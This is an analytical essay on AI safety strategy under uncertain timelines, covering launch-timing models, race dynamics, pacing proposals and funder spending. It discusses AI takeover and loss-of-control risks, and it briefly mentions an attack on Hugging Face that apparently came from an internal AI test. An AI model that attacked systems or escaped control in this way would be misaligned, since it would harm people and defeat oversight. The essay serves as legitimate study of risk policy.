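The ranking can reverse because safety is a neglected field. There is a 25% chance that AI arrives between the fifth and tenth years, when the five-year project would be ready and the ten-year project would not. Fewer people would have worked on safety by then than if AI arrived later, so by Cotton-Barratt's reasoning a finished project would make more difference. If it made three times as much difference as it would later, the five-year project would be worth 0.25 × 3 + 0.55 = 1.3. The five-year project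 ranks first if that multiple is above 2.2.

A higher chance of early arrival can also reverse the ranking, as the third row of the table shows.

| Assumptions | Five-year project | Ten-year project |
|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of arrival within five years, 45% within ten | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| The same chances, but work counts triple if AI arrives between years five and ten | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 20% within five years, 65% within ten | 0.8 | 0.7 |
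| 50% within five years, 75% within ten | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last row is close to Kokotajlo's March 2026 forecast for AI that matches top human experts. He gave such AI about a 10% chance of arriving within a year, so a one-year project worth 0.7 would have an expected value of 0.63, higher than either of the other two projects.

Ord guesses that when a person's best option takes five to ten years, it would still be the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines, because a person's best option is often several times better than the next. The calculation may also undervalue long projects that, unlike a book, are useful before they are finished. For example, a student halfway through a doctorate in AI safety can already do useful research.

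### Hedging against early arrival without betting on it

Ord uses "hedging" to mean putting somewhat more effort into preparing for early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because society will be least prepared for it, and "betting" to mean acting as though early arrival will happen. He thinks governments, universities and civil society hedge too little. He thinks people already working on AI safety hedge strongly and suspects that some are betting, though he says it is hard to know how their work is divided overall.

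Cotton-Barratt's assumption about returns can show how large a hedge should be. Suppose 100 researchers can prepare for either early or late arrival, and they give early arrival a 20% chance. If nobody else will ever join them, 20 of them should prepare for early arrival. If future recruits will add another 100 researchers' worth of work, all of it useful only if AI arrives late, the total is 200. 20% of that is 40, so 40 of the present researchers should prepare for early arrival. If the recruits will add 400 researchers' worth, all 100 present researchers should prepare for early arrival, even though they still think late arrival is four times as likely.

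People who concentrate on the early arrival of advanced AI may expect others to prepare for late arrival, so they are not necessarily overconfident about the date. But some work for late arrival cannot wait for people who join the field later, because it takes many years or because it is what will attract them. Giving What We Can, an organisation whose members pledge part of their income to charity, took 17 years to grow to more than 10,000 members after Toby Ord helped to launch it in 2009. If everyone working on AI safety today put off such projects, far fewer people might be available to take them up later.

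Sarma and colleagues describe a common argument for governments to prepare early. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, the harm could be severe, but if it arrives in 2050, money spent in the 2020s on technical experts and monitoring will still have been useful. They warn that this argument can justify almost any amount of precaution. Badly designed rules also do harm that is easy to overlook, since nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued.

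One proposal is to start with investments that are useful whenever AI arrives, such as the ability to test AI systems, and to state openly which other policies depend on a date. Governments should also decide in advance what evidence would make them reconsider, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own or substantially automating more than half of AI research.

### Plans for a world that has changed

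Planners can assume that governments, companies and technology in 2028 will be roughly like today's, but they can't assume this for 2035. Ord points out that there were no large language models in 2017, which is as far from 2026 as 2035 is. By 2035, the United States will be in the presidential term after next. A financial crash may have ruined today's leading AI companies, and American export controls may have pushed China into building a strong chip industry of its own. Unemployment caused by AI could make voters support rules they would reject today.

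Long-term plans should depend as little as possible on who is in power now or which company is ahead. Ord wants people to be more open to ideas that today's politics rules out, and less willing to compromise their values to please current leaders. People should also avoid claims that would discredit them if AI came late. He told Wiblin that building a European alternative to the American AI companies would be pointless if transformative AI were two years away, but might be the most important project of all if it were ten years away.

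Flexible resources, such as money, political influence and general research skills, are the usual protection against this kind of change because they can be redirected. A detailed agreement with one company, by contrast, may be worthless if a competitor overtakes that company.

### Should everyone work on short timelines?

Some people argue that nearly everyone in AI safety should concentrate on the case where AI arrives soon. In that case, AI will probably resemble today's systems, so researchers can see what to work on. Few people will have had time to help, and the danger may be greater, so there is more risk to reduce. Work aimed at early arrival also often remains useful if AI comes late, while a ten-year project does little good if AI comes in two years.

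Ord accepts that projects paying off within a year or two are more concrete and more neglected, but he rejects blanket advice to take on only those. He told Wiblin that he would prefer people to specialise, so that each prepares for the dates they are best placed to affect and the field as a whole covers the range. He thinks the mistake is to treat one date as certain and have everyone bet on it. This is a good objection to the advice as a rule for a whole field, but it is less help to an individual who can't see what everyone else is doing.

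Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, suggests that the best time to do safety work depends on what a person can contribute. It compares worlds in which AI can do all AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Preventing an AI takeover does more good if the future that follows is better. Two contributors estimated that, without a takeover, the future would be about 30–50% better if this AI arrived in 2035 than in 2027, mainly because a sudden early arrival could let a handful of people seize power. They rated 2045 lower than 2035 because they expect authoritarian countries to have more influence by then.

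On those figures, someone who could lower the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 world would need to lower it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world to do as much good. According to the note, experienced researchers who can start immediately could plausibly manage this. Funders probably could not, because few new projects can make good use of tens of billions of dollars within two years. The note therefore favours the nearer dates for researchers and dates around 2035 for funders. For people trying to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, it tentatively favours 2045.

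The estimates are guesses, and the contributors say they could have reached a different ranking on another day. The estimates also leave out how likely each date is. Suppose a researcher could lower the risk by two percentage points in the 2027 world or by one point in the 2035 world, where the future would be 1.3 times as good. Preparing for 2027 is then worth more, by 2 to 1.3. But if arrival in 2035 is twice as likely, the comparison becomes 2 to 2.6, and she should prepare for 2035.

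### Safety measures that can be used at any time

An AI company can also prepare for an unknown date by choosing safety measures that it could put in place quickly. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind find it plausible that developers will build powerful AI by 2030, so they want their safety measures to be "anytime", meaning ready to implement at short notice. They concentrate on measures that fit how companies already train and run models, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring what it does and restricting who can use its most dangerous abilities.

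Shah and colleagues note that approaches other than theirs could offer stronger theoretical guarantees but might not be ready in time. Their plan assumes that AI's general abilities will not make large, sudden jumps while computing power and research effort grow gradually. It allows for very fast progress in calendar time, provided the company can test its measures on each new level of ability before reaching the next. Measures designed for current models might need to be redone if a different kind of AI replaced today's.

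Shah and colleagues leave harm that an AI system causes by mistake out of their plan, because they think ordinary safety engineering can make severe cases unlikely. They postpone work on goal drift, in which a system's aims change over time, and on new dangers from superintelligence. They also leave out "structural risks", such as gradual disempowerment. These risks arise from the interaction of many people, companies and AI systems, so fixing any one of them would not have prevented the harm.

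Structural risks often call for new norms or institutions, which may take many years to build and which a developer can't create alone. An anytime approach prepares a company in case advanced AI arrives early, but it is only part of a balanced portfolio, because other people still have to start building those norms and institutions.

### How funders and laboratories divide their effort

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a funder who can spend money on safety research, spend it on gaining influence over AI development, or save it and earn a return. Saving leaves more for later, but any money still unspent when AI arrives is wasted. With a median arrival date of 2030 and a problem of medium difficulty, the best plan was to spend about 30% of the funds each year for the rest of the 2020s. The best rate was about 12% with a median of 2040 and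 about 10% with a median of 2050. Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were then spending at most 3%.

These figures depend on guesses about how quickly money would grow and how much good it would do, and they describe 2022 rather than the present. The model also treats all the money as belonging to a single funder. Still, it supports spending faster than funders did at the time. Another reason to spend faster is that savings can disappear before they are needed. The FTX Foundation, one of the two funders the paper named as examples, got its money from a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt less than three weeks after the paper was published.

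A reserve is most valuable if there will be a clear warning. When Cook and Corlouer allowed for a "fire alarm" that would give the funder six months to spend a tenth of the money, the expected result improved by 36%. But the best plan also involved spending more in the early years than it did without the alarm.

AI companies plan to do much of their safety work late. According to Wiblin's introduction to an interview with Ajeya Cotra, they intend to use AI systems for safety and security research once those systems can do much of the work, but none has committed a particular share of this AI labour to it. The plan fits Ord's reason for waiting, because researchers would by then be studying the dangerous systems themselves, with a great deal of help. It also postpones the hardest choice, how much AI labour to assign to safety, until competition may be fiercest and every AI worker assigned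 to safety could instead be improving the company's next model.

Serial depth, the number of stages that must be done one after another, is also a problem for this plan. If making a system safe takes ten such stages of a month each, and the company has six months, a million AI researchers working in parallel will not finish in time unless they can also shorten the stages. Completing four stages beforehand would leave just enough time for the other six.

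## Should AI development slow down while the danger is uncertain?

A company that needs ten months to make a system safe, but has only six, could delay the system by four months. But during the delay, existing AI systems stay in use, people go on dying of diseases that better AI might help cure, and a rival may take the lead. Whether a delay is worth these drawbacks depends on where the danger comes from and what people do with the extra time.

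### What delay does to state risk and step risk

State risk builds up with time. A deployed AI model that might act against its developers' wishes has more chances to do so the longer it stays in use. Step risk comes with each advance in capability, fast or slow, as when a company trains a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, adds the two kinds of risk together at each level of capability:

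cumulative hazard = sum over all levels of (state hazard per month × months spent at the level + step hazard of reaching it).

Suppose AI will advance through ten levels. Each advance carries a step hazard of 0.02, and each month at any level carries a state hazard of 0.002. At three months a level, the cumulative hazard is 10 × 0.02 + 30 × 0.002 = 0.26, which gives a 23% chance of catastrophe. At six months a level, the cumulative hazard is 0.32, which gives a 27% chance. The slower path is more dangerous because it has the same ten steps but twice as many months of exposure to the state hazard.

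Delay therefore lowers step risk only if people use the time to make later steps safer. In this example, safety research would have to cut the hazard by about 19% on average to offset the longer exposure. If it halved the hazard, the chance of catastrophe on the slower path would fall to about 15%.

### A rule for how long to wait

The simplest way to model the choice is to treat the launch of advanced AI as one large step and everything before it as a dangerous state. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes a minimal model of this kind by Damon Binder (2021). Let m be the background hazard, the yearly chance that something other than AI destroys humanity. Let x be the chance that launching AI would destroy humanity, and suppose that safety research makes x fall at a rate of s a year. If a successful launch would end the background danger, the probability of a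 good outcome from launching after t years is

W = e^(−mt) × (1 − x).

Waiting slightly longer lowers the first factor, because something else may go wrong, and raises the second, because the launch becomes safer. The gain is larger than the loss as long as s × x > m × (1 − x). The best moment to launch is therefore when the risk has fallen to

x* = m / (s + m).

Suppose the launch risk is 20% today and falls by 10% a year. If the background hazard is 0.1% a year, x*, the launch risk at which it is best to launch, is about 1%. The launch risk takes ln(0.2 / 0.0099) / 0.1, or about 30 years, to fall to that level. If the background hazard is 2.5% a year, x* is exactly 20%, so the best time to launch is now.

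These two values of m represent different views of what matters. The lower value, 0.1% a year, might be the chance that humanity dies out for some reason other than AI. The higher value, 2.5%, is the yearly chance of death for a person with 40 years left to live, roughly the world average, if that chance never changes. Even if two people agree completely about how dangerous AI is, one who wants humanity to survive would wait for decades, while one who counts only the lives of people now alive would launch immediately.

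The 2.5% figure is too high for the first years of waiting, because most deaths come late in life. About 170,000 people die every day, which adds up to only about 0.8% of the world's population a year. With m at 0.8%, the rule gives a wait of about ten years. The correct wait is somewhat shorter, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age.

| Background hazard per year | Launch risk now | Rate at which the risk falls per year | Risk at which to launch | Wait |
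|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20% | 10% | 1% | 30 years |
| 0.8% | 20% | 10% | 7% | 10 years |
| 2.5% | 20% | 10% | 20% | None |
| 2.5% | 50% | 1% | 71% | None |
| 2.5% | 50% | 10% | 20% | 9 years |
| 2.5% | 50% | 70% | 3% | 4 years |

The last three rows show a pattern that Bostrom also finds in his more detailed models. Waiting achieves too little to justify the delay if safety research is very slow, and a short wait is enough if it is very fast. The longest waits are justified when research moves at a speed in between, so learning that safety research is harder than expected could be a reason to wait longer or not to wait at all.

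### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

Bostrom deliberately considers only people alive today. He compares developing superintelligent AI to risky surgery for a patient with severe heart disease who will die without the operation, and rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette.

His first model offers only two choices, launching superintelligent AI now or never launching it. Without it, the average person has 40 years left. With it, he assumes that medicine would keep everyone's chance of dying as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone immediately, launching raises life expectancy when

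(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97%.

It is easy to mistake this for a claim that people should accept a 97% risk. The figure is the risk at which launching today is as good as never launching, so it is the right standard only if waiting would achieve nothing. To see how much this matters, one can add to the waiting rule the years that people live before and after the launch. On Bostrom's assumptions it becomes

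x* = (m₀ − m₁) / (s + m₀),

where m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400 are a person's yearly chances of dying before and after a successful launch. With no safety progress, x* is 97%. If safety research lowers the risk by 10% a year, x* is 19%. The 97% also depends on the enormous gain in lifespan. If success gave people only 20 extra years, the cut-off between now and never would be 33%.

In Bostrom's later models, which include safety progress, the best delay is usually under ten years unless the risk starts very high and falls slowly. Discounting future benefits by 3% a year lengthens the delay, because the distant centuries of a very long life then count for less. If life after the launch would also be much better, discounting can shorten the delay, since impatient people want the better life sooner. Risk aversion favours waiting, and few people would accept a coin toss that would either double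 their remaining years or kill them immediately.

He also doubts that safety research will advance at a constant rate. Once researchers can study the finished system, he expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and much slower progress after that. In many of the cases he considers, the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying the system widely. In some of them, speeding up development is worthwhile because the productive pause can begin sooner.

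The plan to finish a system and then pause to study it before public release assumes that people can stop at the right moment and that the finished system is safe to study. The attack on Hugging Face came from an internal test, so such a pause would not remove the danger from systems still inside a company. Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

In another version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is. Its risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, which average 50%. The probability that the system fails a safety test equals its actual risk. If researchers could run one test immediately, a pass would lower the average to about 20% and a failure would raise it to about 80%. The best policy therefore makes the launch date depend on the results, with an earlier launch after repeated passes and a later one after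 failures. Such tests are much better at identifying terrible systems than at separating moderately dangerous ones, because a system with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time and one with a 20% risk still passes 80% of the time. Testing has no value if the people in charge would launch regardless of the result.

### Objections to the surgery comparison

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, makes several objections in a reply to Bostrom (Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*). He is troubled that Bostrom leaves future generations out of the new paper, though his earlier work stressed their importance. Bostrom says he has left that analysis for later, and notes that his own 2003 paper found that very long delays could be justified if they made extinction less likely. Häggström thinks this disclaimer is not enough, because politicians and AI companies may use the new paper before that analysis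 exists.

He also objects that Bostrom counts people's well-being but mostly ignores what they want. Many people want their children to outlive them or humanity to continue, and would not accept a large risk to either for a chance of living to 1,000. Bostrom does discuss concern for other people, but only for those already alive.

Häggström's third objection is that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone built superintelligence. This is a serious problem for the surgery comparison, because a surgeon needs the patient's permission, and superintelligence would affect everyone. Bostrom's own analysis shows that people would disagree about the launch date, since the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to want an early launch than the young and comfortable. A long ban would also be imposed on people who had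 not agreed to it, including some who would die waiting for a cure. A vote could make the decision legitimate, but it would not show which date was best.

Häggström adds that, by Bostrom's calculations, an immediate launch is sometimes best even with a 95% risk of disaster. This damages Bostrom's case less than it seems to, because under the rule above, launching at a 95% risk is best only if safety research lowers the risk by less than about 0.06% a year. Anyone who expects research to lower it faster should wait, even if they care only about people alive today.

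Two other assumptions in Bostrom's model matter more. The first is that death is the worst result of a failed launch, which excludes outcomes such as permanent oppression that some people would consider worse. The second is that superintelligent AI is the main route to much longer lives. Bostrom acknowledges that if effective anti-ageing treatments came first, from ordinary medicine or narrower AI, the best launch date could be decades later.

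### Growth against survival

In a 2024 model by Charles Jones, as Bostrom summarises it, AI speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction, and a planner chooses how long to run the AI. The choice depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer (η). With Weitzman's utility function and η = 2, doubling everyone's consumption does half as much good as raising it without limit. A society that is already rich would then gain little from more growth and should not risk extinction for it. Longer lives do not lose value in the same way, so the planner accepts far more risk if AI also lowers death rates.

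In earlier work, Jones treated safety as something societies buy more of as they get richer. Leopold Aschenbrenner applied this idea to existential risk in 2020 and argued that faster growth could improve humanity's long-run chances of survival, even if it increased the danger at first, because society could afford protection sooner. The argument depends on society spending its new wealth on safety.

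### Learning by waiting and learning by scaling up

The waiting rule assumes that people know how dangerous AI is and how fast the danger is falling. If they don't know, they might also slow down to learn more, since waiting before an irreversible step preserves the option of not taking it. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by waiting, where information arrives as time passes however widely people use the technology, from learning by doing, where it comes from developing or using the technology on a larger scale.

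Suppose an AI system has a 20% chance of being dangerous. Full use of it would bring $100 billion of benefits a year if it is safe and cause $300 billion of harm a year if it is dangerous. People can expand its use but can never reduce it. The table shows the expected benefits over two years, in billions of dollars, if people can learn after the first year whether it is dangerous.

| Plan | They learn only by using it | They learn just by waiting |
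|---|---|---|
| Full use from the start | 40 | 40 |
| One-tenth of full use in the first year | 76 | 76 |
| No use in the first year | 20 | 80 |

Holding off on AI development entirely is best if the danger will become clear with time alone, but it wastes a year if the danger will become clear only through experience with AI. Starting on a small scale does well in both cases.

Much of the earlier research considered only one kind of learning. In Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's 2024 model, society learns by waiting. They find that it should adopt a risky technology gradually while it learns, according to Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). In Joshua Gans's 2025 model, people learn from adoption itself, which generally favours adopting faster. People who agree about the danger of AI may therefore disagree about speed because some expect the evidence to come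 from waiting and others expect it to come from adoption.

Koh and Sanguanmoo allow both kinds of learning and add a company that may know more than its regulator. The company is also more willing to take risks than society, because it captures more of the gains or suffers less of the harm. The regulator does not know what the company has learned or exactly how its interests differ. They show that the regulator can give society the best worst-case guarantee by setting an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the scale of the technology that rises over time at a pace that depends on what the regulator has learned so far.

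To set the cap, the regulator works out the path she would follow if she controlled the technology and had only her own information. If the company goes as fast as the cap allows, society gets the same result as on that path. If the company goes more slowly, it has probably seen bad news or wants to wait for more evidence. Since the company is more eager than society, a reason strong enough to hold it back is also a good reason for society to hold back. The company's private knowledge can therefore make it more cautious than the regulator planned, but never less. Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, among policies with the same guarantee, this is the only one the regulator would never have a reason to replace later.

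The theorem is a good argument for adjusting limits as evidence arrives, but it does not determine how fast AI should develop. That depends on the regulator's information, which is poor. The theorem also covers only a single company, so it leaves out competition, and it assumes that the regulator can enforce the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote in June 2026 that a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training large AI models now seems premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm. The attack on Hugging Face came a month later. A regulator using an adaptive limit should tighten it after news like this, although one incident does not prove that the letter was right.

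### A limit on danger and a limit on delay

A government that slows AI development may want to promise both a risk ceiling, which keeps the monthly hazard of catastrophe below a fixed level, and a deadline, which prevents development from falling so far behind schedule that a rival overtakes it. Gan asks whether a regulator can keep both promises without knowing how productive safety research is.

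His scenario begins when AI can fully automate coding and ends when it outperforms top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance that humans irreversibly lose control. The ceiling on the combined hazard for three companies is about 4.9% a month. The deadline allows each milestone to arrive up to 12 months late, which is roughly how long a rival would need to catch up.

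Without any safety research, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, a rate at which catastrophe would come after about 11 days on average. This is about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve the hazard about 5.84 times. In Gan's scenario, a company that used all its computing power for safety would need about 2.94 months for each halving. The least time it could take is

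5.84 × 2.94 ≈ 17.2 months.

The time available is 18 + 12 = 30 months, so the two promises might be compatible. But if safety research were less than 57% (17.2/30) as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could keep both.

Even at 57%, success would require using all the computing power for safety throughout the 30 months, leaving none for developing the next model. Gan therefore proposes a plan that a company could follow, which he calls "learn-then-replay". The company does only safety research for 12 months, then carries out the development it would otherwise have done. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so this development takes an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. The company can keep both promises this way if safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan assumes. He does not know whether any policy would work between 57%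 and 69%.

At 69%, learn-then-replay leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. If anything, the difference is larger, because the 75% figure assumes more productive safety research. But customers would receive no AI services for 30 months and would lose 13% of the value of their services over five years.

If the hazard stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77%. The chance is much lower under the plan because safety research keeps the hazard far below the ceiling for most of that time. Slowing down without useful safety research can increase the risk, as in the example of the ten levels. When Gan assumes that safety research achieves nothing, limiting capability research enough to use the extra year raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

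Gan's results also help explain when Bostrom's advice to pause late would be right. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause for safety research at the beginning cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%, and no later start does better. A late pause is better if stronger models make safety research three times as productive and half of what researchers learn early becomes useless as AI advances. Starting in the tenth month would then leave a 27% chance of catastrophe, compared with 30% for starting at once. Much of the disagreement is about whether the danger is concentrated at the launch of a finished system, as Bostrom assumes, or builds up while companies train and run increasingly capable models, as Gan assumes.

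Every number in the scenario rests on judgement. The 18 months and the 75% come from the AI Futures Project's forecasters, who also guessed that strict oversight would reduce the risk to about 40%. Gan treats that oversight as a year's pause and calculates that, to produce the reduction, a month of safety research at the usual level would have to remove 8.3% of all later hazard. Nobody has measured how much it actually removes. The required time is sensitive to such guesses. If the risk at full speed were 13% instead of 75%, the hazard would be a tenth as high, and meeting the same ceiling would take at least 7 months instead of 17. Gan also assumes that companies obey the rules and that outside assessors can measure the hazard.

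A government could also shift computing power from customers to safety research without slowing development. In his companion paper, Gan finds that giving up about two months' worth of customer services in this way would reduce a 75% chance of catastrophe to 51%, or a 25% chance to 14%. These reductions are much smaller than the one from learn-then-replay.

### Calls to pace the frontier

Gan took his figures from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals from August 2026. As Gan describes them, one would temporarily pause improvements to the most capable models. Another would reserve at least 70% of a company's computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research. A third would require companies to use models at least nine months old for their AI research. The fourth would limit the existential risk from each company to 1% a month,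 as judged by outside assessors.

The last option is less strict than it may sound. If three companies each ran at the limit for 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 1 − e^(−0.9), or about 59%. This option would also be the hardest to enforce, because assessors would have to measure a danger experts can only guess at. Inspectors could check the use of computing power more easily, but they might struggle to tell safety research from capability research.

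*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called on the whole industry to improve AI more slowly. Amodei argued that AI was advancing extremely fast, partly because companies were using it to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face incident showed what more capable agents might do. He did not ask for a halt, and expects progress to "still seem fast". He wrote that even "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time for alignment research (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). He thinks this is possible because researchers can learn so much from current models about what can go wrong.

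In Gan's terms, Amodei claims that safety research has become very productive. He is well placed to judge, but he also runs a company that was preparing to go public, and Gan notes that Amodei's optimism gives regulators no number to rely on. A year could be extremely valuable if Amodei is right, but if he is wrong, it could mostly add a year of exposure to systems that are already dangerous.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with governments helping where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

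Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk endorsed the call but doubted that research would slow, and suggested that companies could keep new abilities from the public instead. That would make misuse harder, but companies would still train and run stronger models themselves.

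Political leaders were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's state-run *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance and exclude China. Evaluators can check whether a company keeps its promises, but this slows development only if companies or governments also agree on a limit.

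In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation and described what Anthropic had done voluntarily to follow them. Amodei also argued that the risk from AI depends on how developers train, test and restrict their systems, so building it is not like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. The waiting rule supports this argument. If the background hazard is 0.1% a year and the launch risk starts at 20%, doubling the rate at which safety research lowers the launch risk, from 10% to 20% a year, shortens the best wait from 30 years to about 18 and halves the risk that remains at launch, from about 1% to 0.5%.

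## How do rivals behave when nobody knows where the threshold lies?

A limit on AI development works only if rivals keep to it, and they would have to agree on it without knowing how close the danger is. Economists have studied this problem in the laboratory, with climate change in mind. For *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and put them into groups of ten. Each group could avoid a shared loss by contributing enough poker chips to a common pool. The instructions did not mention the climate, and Barrett and Dannenberg think the results apply equally to other dangerous thresholds.

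Each player had €11 to spend on up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 each and up to ten expensive ones at €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Players first proposed a group target and pledged a contribution of their own, neither of which was binding. After seeing everyone's proposals and pledges, they all chose their contributions at the same time. They played five practice rounds with changing partners, then one round for real money.

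A hundred students played each of four versions. In the first, they knew both the threshold and the loss. In the second, the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. In the third, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and in the fourth both were uncertain. A computerised spinning wheel picked the unknown values after everyone had contributed.

When players knew the threshold, 18 of the 20 groups avoided the loss, including all ten that did not know how large it would be. In each of the two failures, one player contributed far less than promised. When players did not know the threshold, all 20 groups suffered the loss. Sixteen of them had contributed too little to have any chance of avoiding it, and the best of the others had a 20% chance. Players who did not know the threshold proposed higher targets than those who did, about 166 chips on average, but contributed only about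 78.

### Why the location matters more than the damage

When players know the threshold, each can see that their own contribution is decisive. If the other nine contribute 15 chips each, the tenth player's 15 chips cost €6, return €0.75 and prevent a loss of €15, so contributing is in that player's own interest. Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that in such cases "nature herself enforces an agreement". Uncertainty about the damage hardly matters, because even the smallest possible loss, €10, is more than the €5.25 a player would save by contributing nothing.

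If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, no single chip is likely to be decisive. Once the group has contributed 100, one more expensive chip lowers the probability of the loss by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the player who buys it. With the €0.05 return, the player gets €0.20 for €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the ten players together. The game is therefore a prisoners' dilemma, in which they would all be better off if everyone bought every chip, but each does better by leaving the expense to the others.

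The same reasoning shows how precisely players must know the threshold. Let X be the loss, c the cost of an expensive chip, b its return to the buyer and w the width of the range in which the threshold might lie. Buying the chip is worthwhile for the player if X/w is at least c − b, or

w ≤ X / (c − b) = 15 / 0.95 ≈ 15.8 chips.

*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), a follow-up with 300 more students, tested three narrower ranges and compared them with two of the earlier versions.

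| Where the threshold could be | Average group contribution | Groups that avoided the loss | Players who contributed at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 151 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 154 | 4 of 10 for certain; the others had a 30–80% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 117 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 113 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 77 | None for certain; one had a 7% chance | 18% |

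Cooperation collapsed when the range of possible thresholds widened from 10 chips to 20, as the formula predicts. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 raised contributions by half, but still no group avoided catastrophe. Better forecasts of AI danger might similarly make companies more careful long before they made them careful enough to avoid catastrophe. The extra care would still reduce the harm if danger grew gradually, but it wouldn't help if there were a sharp threshold and companies crossed it anyway.

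### Trading safety for speed

Unlike the students, AI companies also compete for a prize. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model teams that can improve their chances of finishing first by neglecting safety. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will be safe if it wins. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, so choosing more safety makes a win less likely but more valuable.

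Suppose a team's skill is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, no team knows even its own skill, and each cares only about winning safely. With n teams, each does best to choose a safety level of 1/n if the others do the same. The chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Each team in the larger race is less likely to win, so it has less to gain from making its own AI safe, but lowering safety gives it as large an advantage as in the smaller one.

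Knowing more about one another makes these teams more dangerous. If everyone can see everyone's skill, the second-best team can win only by abandoning safety, and the best team can keep only as much safety as its lead allows. The average lead is 1/3 with two teams, so the average chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. Less hostility reduces the danger. If two teams that did not know their skills each valued the other's safe success half as highly as their own, both would choose full safety.

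Newer models support the concern about the number of rivals. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model an industry with a fixed pool of resources. They find that splitting the pool among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk of doom, depending on whether the market is above or below the critical size. A government would need to know which is the case to predict whether limiting firms' resources would reduce the risk.

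*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) estimates how much of the danger comes from the contest for commercial leadership. In its illustrative model, three competing companies get through the period of fastest progress in 18 months, while a common rule on research would extend it to 69 months. If full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, the contest accounts for about 65% of the extra risk from racing. The rest arises because a company that speeds up does not bear all the danger it creates. If every company published its discoveries immediately, all would slow to the coordinated pace, since none could get ahead. This result does not contradict *Racing to the Precipice*, because knowing a rival's skill reveals who is ahead but does not remove the lead.

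### The suicide region

If a catastrophe would be bad enough, one might expect rivals to hold back out of self-interest. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that they would not. In his model, two players each decide whether to deploy AGI first. Let V be its value, π the probability that it is safe, D the loss to each player if it is not, I the cost of deploying it, and S the share of the value that goes to the player who comes second. The expected payoffs are

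first player = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

second player = SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a player goes first or second, so it cancels out of the comparison. Going first is better whenever V is above I / [(1 − 2S)π], however large D is. But deploying has a positive expected value only if V is above [I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π]. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", because players there rush to deploy something they expect to make them worse off.

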